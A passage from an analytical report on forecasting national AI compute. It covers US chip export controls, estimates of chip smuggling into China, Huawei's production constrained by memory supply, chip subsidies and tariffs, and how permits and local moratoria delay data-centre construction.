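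BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, covers this gap. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. These are companies headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Centres that already had them must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

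The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file reports. BIS also formally repealed the diffusion framework.

The threshold for a "significant" volume is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of peak chip speed used in American rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several linked to work as one. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. In 100 days at 40% of peak speed, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half a percent of what xAI used to train Grok 4. If BIS enforces the limit, Chinese companies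 can't train a leading model by renting chips below the threshold.

The rule doesn't justify a forecast of zero rentals. BIS will decide licence applications case by case and hasn't said how many it expects to grant. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts and products that users see. Some Chinese technology companies need a great deal of compute for these systems, and an inspector can't easily tell from outside what a rented chip is calculating. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Chinese companies may also still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. A reasonable range for 2027 might run from a small fraction of the earlier rental volume to more than half of it.

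Forecasters could have foreseen the content of this rule, since King and others had been writing about rented chips for months, but not its date. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The rule's authorship was also unusual. The announcement from BIS (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, not to BIS's own staff, so a forecast based on how BIS normally behaves would have modeled the wrong agency.

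### What forecasters expected and what happened

Customs records are the best check on the overall division of chips, because almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan and trade data show where they go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share was 78% in the first half of 2026, as reported in Taiwan by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so forecasters who count chips instead of compute will overstate its share of compute almost twofold.

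The H20 explains part of that difference. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly H20s and H800s, another slowed-down chip. By IFP's figures, a B30A is more than 12 times as powerful as an H20, so a million H20s amount to about 160,000 H100-equivalents at most. That may understate their usefulness, because the H20 has fast memory and, according to IFP, outperforms the H100 at running trained models.

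Dean projected that China's share would hold steady at about 12%, which looks close to Epoch AI's figure of 10%, although his definition was broader. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers only large clusters, put the United States at 75% and China at 15% in early 2025, a ratio of 5 to 1, compared with 7 to 1 in the customs data. IFP's assumptions imply a Chinese share of 6% under a ban with smuggling and 16% under conservative sales with elastic supply. Epoch AI's figure falls between the two, as expected for a period in which the United States allowed some chips and banned others. However, this is not a clean test of IFP's scenarios, since most of the data predate 2026.

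ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's stock of chips in two ways, from chip supply and from the compute that Chinese models require. Both estimates came out near 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the analysts were confident only that the figure was correct within an order of magnitude.

Forecasters did worse on legal imports. One detailed forecast from early 2026 put China's acquisitions for the year at about 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. Legal H200s would supply 60% of this and Huawei 25%. The rest would come from smuggling and from chips made abroad for Huawei through intermediaries. The forecast treated it as a remote possibility that China would block imports or that the United States would change its mind. IFP had made a similar judgement the previous October, when Chinese regulators had just barred companies from buying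 the H20. It thought that such restrictions would probably be short-lived if Beijing cared about keeping up.

The first H200s arrived in China about seven months after the American rule. In August, China let ByteDance and Tencent import limited numbers, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company reportedly had an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to ServerNews' *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026, in Russian), which drew on Reuters. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, who reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China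 in the quarter to 25 October and no plans for more. She did not give a reason, and Washington had not withdrawn its approval.

$2.4 billion would buy 44,000 to 60,000 H200s at $40,000 to $55,000 a chip, the price range that IFP cites from 2025. That is hard to reconcile with 600,000 in Hong Kong, unless Nvidia charged far less or had recorded most of the sales in earlier quarters. The forecast's 60% share for H200s corresponds to about 730,000 chips, so the forecast may have been nearly right about how many Nvidia would ship but wrong about whether they would reach Chinese data centres. Without any H200s, the forecast's other sources add up to 128,000 B300-equivalents, which is below the bottom of its 90% interval.

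The American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the same chips count as exported in one set of statistics and as unavailable in another. If Beijing let in all 600,000 chips, they would add about 158,000 B300-equivalents to China's usable compute. In IFP's scenario of a ban with smuggling, this would cut the American advantage from 11.7 to 8.6.

These forecasters thought carefully about which chip sales the US government would permit, but much less about which ones the Chinese government would accept. A sale needs the consent of both governments and the seller, so the chance of large legal imports is a product of three probabilities. If each party had an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all three agree would be about 51%.

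### How long a rule takes to have an effect

Restrictions on chips work quickly. Within about two weeks of the November rule, Nanos and colleagues relayed reports that Nvidia had told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries named in the rule. Dell and Supermicro had told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Banks had suspended loans for related projects, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

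The earlier H20 requirement also had a fast effect. Official Nvidia exports to China paused, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei became the country's largest source of new compute within the year, at least by rated speed.

A sudden halt in chip sales affects a country's total compute gradually, because the country keeps the chips it has. Suppose a country starts the year with 2 million H100-equivalents and would import another 1.5 million evenly over the year. If a ban stops imports at the end of March, the country will have about 5% less compute at the end of April than it would have had without the ban. By the end of December it will have 32% less, or about 2.4 million H100-equivalents instead of 3.5 million.

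Loosening export controls takes longer to have an effect than tightening them, as the H200 shows. Washington can block shipments on its own, but imports also depend on China accepting the chips, and even companies that want them have to wait for inspections, licences and customs. A model could reasonably assume that a new ban takes effect within weeks and a new permission over two or three quarters, with some chance that the permission never leads to any imports.

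Controls on chipmaking tools take effect much more slowly, because factories keep running the machines they already own. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker's output is growing 40% a year and it has already received the tools for the coming year's expansion. A complete ban on new tools would not affect output in the first year, but would leave it 29% lower than it would otherwise have been in the second year and 49% lower in the third. Stockpiling lengthens the delay. IFP notes that China bought so much equipment in 2024, with government subsidies, that several American and allied toolmakers earned well over 40% of their revenue there despite the restrictions.

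Stocks of components also delay the effect of export controls. Before the January 2025 rule on factories' customers, Huawei had reportedly used intermediaries to get 2.9 million processor dies, the bare silicon inside a chip, from TSMC. IFP calculates that this is enough for 290,000 B300-equivalents. The estimates IFP collected of Huawei's 2025 output range from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents, so the dies could last between two and seven years, although Huawei may run out of memory sooner. A forecaster who looked for the rule's effect in Huawei's 2025 production would have found very little and might have wrongly concluded that the rule had failed.

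Once a ban on tools begins to work, the target country also has difficulty escaping it. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, sold its first commercial immersion machines in 2003. Fifteen years later, in 2018, TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips, the generation China is now trying to mass-produce. IFP cites an analyst who doubts that China will win a meaningful share of the market for immersion machines within ten years.

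These delays determine which policies belong in a given forecast. *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think* argues that if very powerful AI arrives soon, policies that change how many chips a country can make will come too late to affect it. An addendum written after readers objected concedes that controls on chip exports probably would matter. For a forecast of 2027, the H200 decision and the remote-access rule are worth modelling in detail, while a tool ban adopted now would have little effect. By 2030 the tool ban could be more important, if it is still in force.

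## Smuggling and Chinese chip production

Smuggling and domestic chip production can replace part of the compute that an export control removes, so the actual loss can be smaller than the rule implies. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had legally imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the United States banned their export to China in April 2025, or roughly 44,000 a quarter if they arrived over five quarters. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during the three months of the ban. Epoch AI converts that to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, because many of the chips were from Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell generation. Some of this smuggling would have happened without the ban, so the ban did reduce China's compute, but by less than the lost H20 imports.

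### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Legal imports and domestic production had supplied about 1.2 million, so smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The estimate combines a count of chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain with a count of chips resold on China's grey market. A smuggled chip normally goes through both stages, so the two counts should roughly agree.

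For diversion, Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases supply 89% of the total. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers, worth about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other 111,000 are chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. The calculation is then

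chips diverted to China = alleged diversions × share that is true and reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

A rough version of the calculation starts with three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others, or about 190,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which reduces the total to 153,000. It also assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, and dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000. The median in Epoch AI's own simulation is 530,000.

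The estimate depends most on the detection rate, for which there is little evidence. Epoch AI based its figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The rough calculation gives 1.5 million if investigators catch only 10% of smuggling and 255,000 if they catch 60%.

The Megaspeed entry is also disputed. Nvidia's first audit found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without Megaspeed, the rough estimate falls from 610,000 to about 435,000. But two people who know Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*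 (Free Malaysia Today, November 2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to her.

The resale calculation multiplies the number of grey-market vendors by the chips each one sells in a year. The middle values of Epoch AI's ranges for 2024 are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to roughly 145,000. The method comes from the Center for a New American Security, whose median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips (CNAS 2025). ChinaTalk's estimate also builds on that work, so the similarity of the three results is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

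The resale count gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI averages it with the diversion count, which narrows the interval. Diversion alone gives 180,000 to 1.6 million, and resale alone gives 230,000 to 2.3 million. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two counts are independent, but both rely on some of the same investigations, so a forecaster might prefer a range of 200,000 to 2 million.

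The yearly flow of smuggled chips matters more for forecasting future compute than the accumulated total. Epoch AI's central estimates are about 160,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The threefold rise came from tighter export controls, a larger supply of chips and the arrival of Nvidia's Blackwell.

### Gaps in trade statistics

Customs records offer a separate check, because the exporting and importing countries should both record a shipment. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

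The $3.2 billion difference is informative because importers and exporters have different incentives to declare the chips correctly. Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so the importer can declare them correctly. The exporter has to hide them from Malaysia, which introduced permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a shipment of servers that the owners had declared as electrical components. If the shipment had reached China and been declared correctly there, it would have widened the gap.

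Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases imply a price of $15,000 to $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At those prices, $3.2 billion would buy 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents, or about 30% of the median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

Trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis point out that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. If a Taiwanese server passes through Malaysia, China therefore counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. This helps explain why China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does.

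The same rule could create a gap in Malaysia's trade data without any smuggling, because Malaysia makes servers itself. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks there since 2023, and that Supermicro's new plant can ship up to 5,000 racks a month. If a Malaysian factory sells ordinary servers to China through Singapore or Hong Kong, Malaysia may record the stopover as the destination while China records Malaysia as the origin. The trade category includes both ordinary and AI servers. Comparing Malaysia's exports to Singapore and Hong Kong with those two places' exports to China would show how much of the gap these indirect sales explain.

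Nanos and colleagues use prices to answer the objection that these imports could be ordinary servers. China's server imports from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit in 2026. If an ordinary server costs $15,000 and an AI server $450,000, an average of $350,000 means that AI servers make up 77% of the units and 99% of the value. Even if the assumed prices are somewhat wrong, AI servers must account for nearly all of the value.

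A high price doesn't prove that a sale was illegal, however. The United States began licensing H200s for China in 2026, and the eight in a typical server would cost $320,000 to $440,000 at the chip prices in the previous section. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China, and those would cost $1.6 to $2.2 billion. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, so licensed chips could account for at most a fifth of it.

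Using their own data and public records, Nanos and colleagues conclude that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents if the chips are all H100s, which draw about 1.3 kW each in a server, and about 2 million if they are mostly Blackwells. Epoch AI's estimate is far lower, but it stops a year earlier. If smuggling in 2026 only matched 2025, Epoch AI's median would reach 1.14 million by the end of 2026.

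For 2026 alone, the $11 billion corresponds to 620,000 to 720,000 H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress had assumed that smugglers would divert 4% of American production, or about 1.05 million. A forecaster could use 500,000 to 1.1 million for the year and a wider range for 2027, because smuggling routes are changing. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that banks had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres even before the United States issued its November rule on remote access. That rule could also increase smuggling, because Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips abroad have more reason to smuggle them into China.

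### Forecasting Huawei's output from its memory

Home production is the other term that responds to controls. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the United States has restricted since December 2024. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (September 2026), Epoch AI therefore starts from memory:

Huawei's compute = usable memory × chips per unit of memory × performance per chip

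Epoch AI expects Chinese suppliers to provide enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, or about 23 million GB at 96 GB per chip. A 950DT has about half the processing power of an H100, so these chips would equal about 120,000 H100s, or 0.5% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

Huawei's actual output is higher because it has other sources of memory. In the table, the per-chip performance figures come from Epoch AI, and the last column multiplies them by the number of chips.

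| Huawei chip, 2026 | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese firms can make | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **about 870,000** |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000, which is under 4% of Nvidia's output but well above the estimates that the Institute for Progress used for 2026. Using 880,000 in the Institute's scenarios, with its other assumptions unchanged, cuts the American advantage under a ban from 31 times to about 15 times without smuggling, and from 11.7 times to about 8 times with smuggling.

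Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory should run out in 2026, so the ban on memory exports may do more damage in 2027 than in its first two years. After that, chip output depends on how fast Chinese companies can make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, the largest of them, was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI uses a forecast of 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 65 to 75% of CXMT's HBM and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip.

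Even with this expansion, Huawei would produce only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using Chinese HBM alone, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's advantage into two parts:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per GB of memory | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total compute** | **about 200×** | **about 100×** |

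China's memory shortage eases, but Nvidia's chips improve much faster than Huawei's. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, to keep fitting about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area through 2030. Export controls on memory therefore limit Huawei's output most now, but controls on lithography limit it more by 2028.

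Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese firms supplied to it, its output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion. The calculation also assumes that SMIC could make enough processors to use all that memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity would stop limiting Huawei's output by the end of 2025, but that forecast did not allow for an elevenfold increase in memory.

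The 1% figure leaves out chips with slower memory. If Huawei kept making 750,000 of them a year, they would add about 0.4 percentage points in 2028. Huawei's share in 2028 is 3.2% when measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more than arithmetic for running trained models. Huawei may also improve its chips faster than Epoch AI assumed. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that Huawei presented an accelerated roadmap in September. Doubling the performance of every Huawei chip would raise its share from 1% to 2%, so an error of this size would not change the conclusion.

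### The Horinger data centre

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of a site in Inner Mongolia to study how Huawei uses its chips. They measured the cooling equipment on the buildings, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could use. They took moving fans and water vapour as signs that a building was in use. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier.

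The estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, because the images can't show which chips are inside. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only 7% of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

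Although 81,000 H100-equivalents are only 7% of the largest site's compute, running them at 40% of peak speed for 100 days would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than half of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Huawei's software makes 40% of peak speed hard to reach, however. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, couldn't complete a run, and went back to Nvidia chips.

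### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Export controls give Chinese buyers a reason to choose Chinese chips, but they also withhold the tools and memory needed to make those chips. People who expect the added demand to outweigh the restrictions can cite DeepSeek, which reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run models, but not to train them (TechNode, 2026). Jensen Huang has called the shift to Huawei a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Epoch AI describes how this shift could reinforce itself, as Chinese AI companies find faults in Huawei's software and Huawei fixes them, which attracts more users.

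Controls can also redirect investment. Huawei plans to stack layers of processing circuits, which would partly make up for its lack of advanced lithography. Most of the bonding machines it needs are not under American control. The Dutch company Besi, which makes some of them, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei doesn't expect to use the technique in its AI chips until 2030.

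Evidence from other industries suggests that export controls reduce trade by more than they require. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors, covers American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not cover. Crosignani and his co-authors found no evidence that the suppliers replaced them with customers in the United States or friendly countries. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment fell. The researchers also noted that China had responded by promoting domestic innovation and buying similar technology from non-American firms.

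This finding applies only partly to AI chips. When suppliers stop selling to customers they could legally serve, they leave Chinese competitors a larger market than the rule alone would. But a Chinese company that loses access to Nvidia's best chips can't buy an equivalent from a European or Japanese firm. Unlike many of the suppliers in the study, Nvidia also has other buyers for its chips.

The same difference weakens a second argument, that controls slow American progress by reducing the revenue that pays for research. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimates that if American chip companies lost all their sales to China, their revenue would fall by more than $70 billion in the first year and they would cut research spending by about a quarter. That scenario is much more drastic than the present controls, which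 don't cover most ordinary chips. It also assumes that companies don't replace the lost sales. This is reasonable for makers of older chips, who have spare capacity, but not for Nvidia while demand exceeds supply. A forecaster could therefore leave this effect out of a two-year compute forecast and include a small one in a forecast for 2030.

Those who think export controls hold China back compare its chip production with what it could import. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei are consistent with this. The Council also argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. This claim is too strong, because a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's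 2026 production would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost as many as Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

The two sides can both be right about different years. In the Institute for Progress's conservative scenario, legal sales would bring China about 4.3 million H100-equivalents a year. Huawei's total output from Chinese HBM in 2028 would be about 1 million, so controls would leave China with less compute that year even if they had caused every chip Huawei made. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic case where Chinese memory production grows 18-fold from its level at the end of 2026. Controls would have to be responsible for between a quarter and a third of that output to replace 4.3 million in lost imports. The required share would be much larger if China's purchases had grown with the world market. Even then, China would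 have gained a more secure supply, since the United States can stop selling chips to China at short notice but can't easily shut down a Chinese factory.

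## Industrial policy, public money and permission to build

In a compute forecast, subsidies, tariffs, state investment and building permits each change spending, cost per chip, or the time until a site has electric power. The lags in the table are rough.

| Decision | What it changes | Lag before compute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for chip factories | Cost and supply of chips | Four years or more |
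| Tariffs on chips and servers | Cost per chip | Weeks to months |
| State investment in data centres | Spending | One to three years |
| Conditions on power, water and grid costs | Cost of building and running a site | Until the next permit |
| Moratoria and permit freezes | Time until a site has power | One to three years |

### Subsidies for chip factories

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 set aside $39 billion for American chip factories and added a tax credit worth 25% of the investment. A 2025 law raised the credit to 35%, and factories qualify only if construction begins by the end of 2026.

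Results so far have been uneven. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. It later postponed the start to 2025, but began volume production in late 2024. Intel announced two factories in Ohio in January 2022 and expected production in 2025, but in February 2025 it moved the date to 2030 or 2031. A forecaster who had added both companies' promised output to the American total for 2026 would have been right about TSMC but wrong about Intel.

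In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly from grants it had promised the company but not yet paid. Intel no longer had to reach construction milestones to receive that money. The deal strengthened Intel's finances but weakened the link between public money and factory output that a compute forecast needs.

China's main state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. Forecasters risk counting this money twice, because Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei already assumes a rapid expansion of Chinese memory production, and state money is part of the reason to expect that expansion.

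Research on industrial policy helps with the size of these effects. Older studies often found that subsidised industries did badly, but governments tend to subsidise industries that are already in trouble. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (2024), by Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik, reviews newer studies that separate the effect of the policy from the reasons for choosing the industry. These studies are generally more favourable, and several find that temporary support led to lasting growth in the targeted industries. The review also stresses that results depend on the setting and on how capable the government is. Much of the debate is about whether such policies are worth their cost, but a compute forecaster can set that question aside because a wasteful subsidy still adds chips if it gets a factory built.

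In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), Pinelopi Goldberg and four co-authors, including Juhász and Lane, found that government support had been vital to the chip industry's growth everywhere, and that China's subsidies were not unusually large for the size of its market. Chipmakers get cheaper and better with experience, but in the paper's preliminary estimates this effect is smaller than people commonly believe, and much of the benefit crosses borders. TSMC's customers, for example, carry knowledge between countries when they work with its factories.

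Both findings affect a forecast. If learning is modest, an early subsidy doesn't give a country a lead that keeps growing by itself. If knowledge crosses borders, a subsidy raises world output by more than it raises the subsidising country's share. But Goldberg and her co-authors warn that companies choose whether to share knowledge. Export controls restrict that choice, so spillovers to China are probably weaker now than in the years the study covers.

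### Tariffs and state capital

Servers make up 71% of a training cluster's cost in the Institute for Progress's breakdown. If buyers paid all of a 25% tariff on servers, the cluster would cost about 18% more, and a fixed budget would buy 15% less compute. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, that would be a delay of about two months.

A tariff's exemptions matter more than its headline rate. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, but exempted chips for American data centres. The tariff's main effect was to give the government a share of H200 sales to China, because those chips pass through the United States for testing. In a forecast of American compute, the right value for the tariff was close to zero.

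State-backed investors add to spending on data centres. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, was among the first investors in Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre programme that OpenAI announced in January 2025. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. The money was available before the chips were. In November 2025 the US government let the Emirati company G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At about 2 kW per chip with cooling, they would use 70 MW, roughly a third of the first phase and 1.4% of the campus. As long as chip supply is inelastic, Gulf money changes who gets chips more than how many are made.

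### Announced and built capacity

Companies announce far more data-centre capacity than they will build. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) counts more than 200 GW announced worldwide, but forecasts that companies will build only a little over 100 GW in the next five years.

Applications for grid connections overstate it even more, because a developer can apply in several places at once. In August 2026 companies were asking to connect 474 GW of new demand in Texas, about 90% of it for data centres, according to the law firm Foley's note to developers, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The state grid's record peak demand is about 85 GW.

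In April 2026 several news outlets reported that half of the American datacenter capacity due that year would be late or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, traced the claim to the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW in 2026 and counted only 5 GW under construction. Satellite images showed more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. The paper's forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% in six months for sites that the cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they rent.

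The three analysts work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its forecast to technology companies and investors, so they have an interest in defending it. But their explanation is plausible. Sightline counted publicly announced projects, including many with no customer, financing or equipment. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations by February.

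Many delays have nothing to do with politics. The first 50 MW of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius took 10 or 11 months instead of the planned four, because suppliers delivered late and installation was slow. A forecaster who attributes every late site to local opposition will overestimate the effect of the next moratorium.

### How permits delayed one campus by two years

Oracle's planned campus in southern New Mexico, part of Stargate, shows how permits can delay a project that has money and a customer. Knuhtsen and colleagues followed it through public filings. Oracle's partners planned to generate electricity on site with gas turbines, split into two small power systems. Under federal air rules, a plant that could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year faces a much stricter review. The requested limits were 248.9 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides. State regulators replied that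 the two systems could emit up to 521 and 388 tons.

In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the state postponed its decision to July and ordered a hearing. Oracle withdrew the turbines in April and applied to use fuel cells, which emit far less. Fuel cells also need gas, but the state land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses such pipelines, objected that a state historic-preservation office had not approved the pipeline, and in May FERC opened a full review. In June, Oracle was still telling investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects it in 2029.

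A July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centres and offer federal land for them. The order can't overrule a state land office or a county zoning board, and in New Mexico a federal agency was one of the obstacles. A forecast should therefore assume that federal help has little effect where only state or local permits are still missing.

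### Local moratoria

Counts of moratoria, or temporary bans on approving new projects, have risen quickly, though the sources count them differently. The technology newsletter Interconnected tracked 55 active local moratoria in April 2026 and 183 after Texas paused grid connections in August. SemiAnalysis counted more than 300 by October.

On 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul halted new data centres that draw 50 MW or more. Randolph (2026), in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, reports that the pause lasts up to a year and exempts projects whose applications for certain state permits were already complete. At the time, projects in the state, not all of them data centres, were waiting for more than 12 GW of grid connections, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

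Voters have mostly supported restrictions on data centres. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, cites a count by Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections. Voters had decided 47 local measures by 4 November and chose tighter controls in 46 of them. This count overstates national opposition, because such measures reach the ballot mainly where opponents have organised. The main complaints are about electricity prices, water and the environment. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that opposition crosses party lines.

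The effect on construction has been much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports SemiAnalysis's audit of each planned site. Areas with moratoria contained about 21 GW of planned capacity, but only three projects, totaling 2.3 GW, were likely to be delayed. The other projects already had permits, were outside the restricted zone, or didn't need approval until after the pause ended. A forecaster who removed all 21 GW would have overstated the delay ninefold. For comparison, SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to come online in the United States in 2027.

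The audit covers only projects that developers have already planned, so it misses sites that are never proposed. The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium in November although it had no applications for very large sites. Neither decision shows up as a delayed project. If a site takes four years from land purchase to delivery, as Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can, these pauses would lead to fewer completed sites around 2030.

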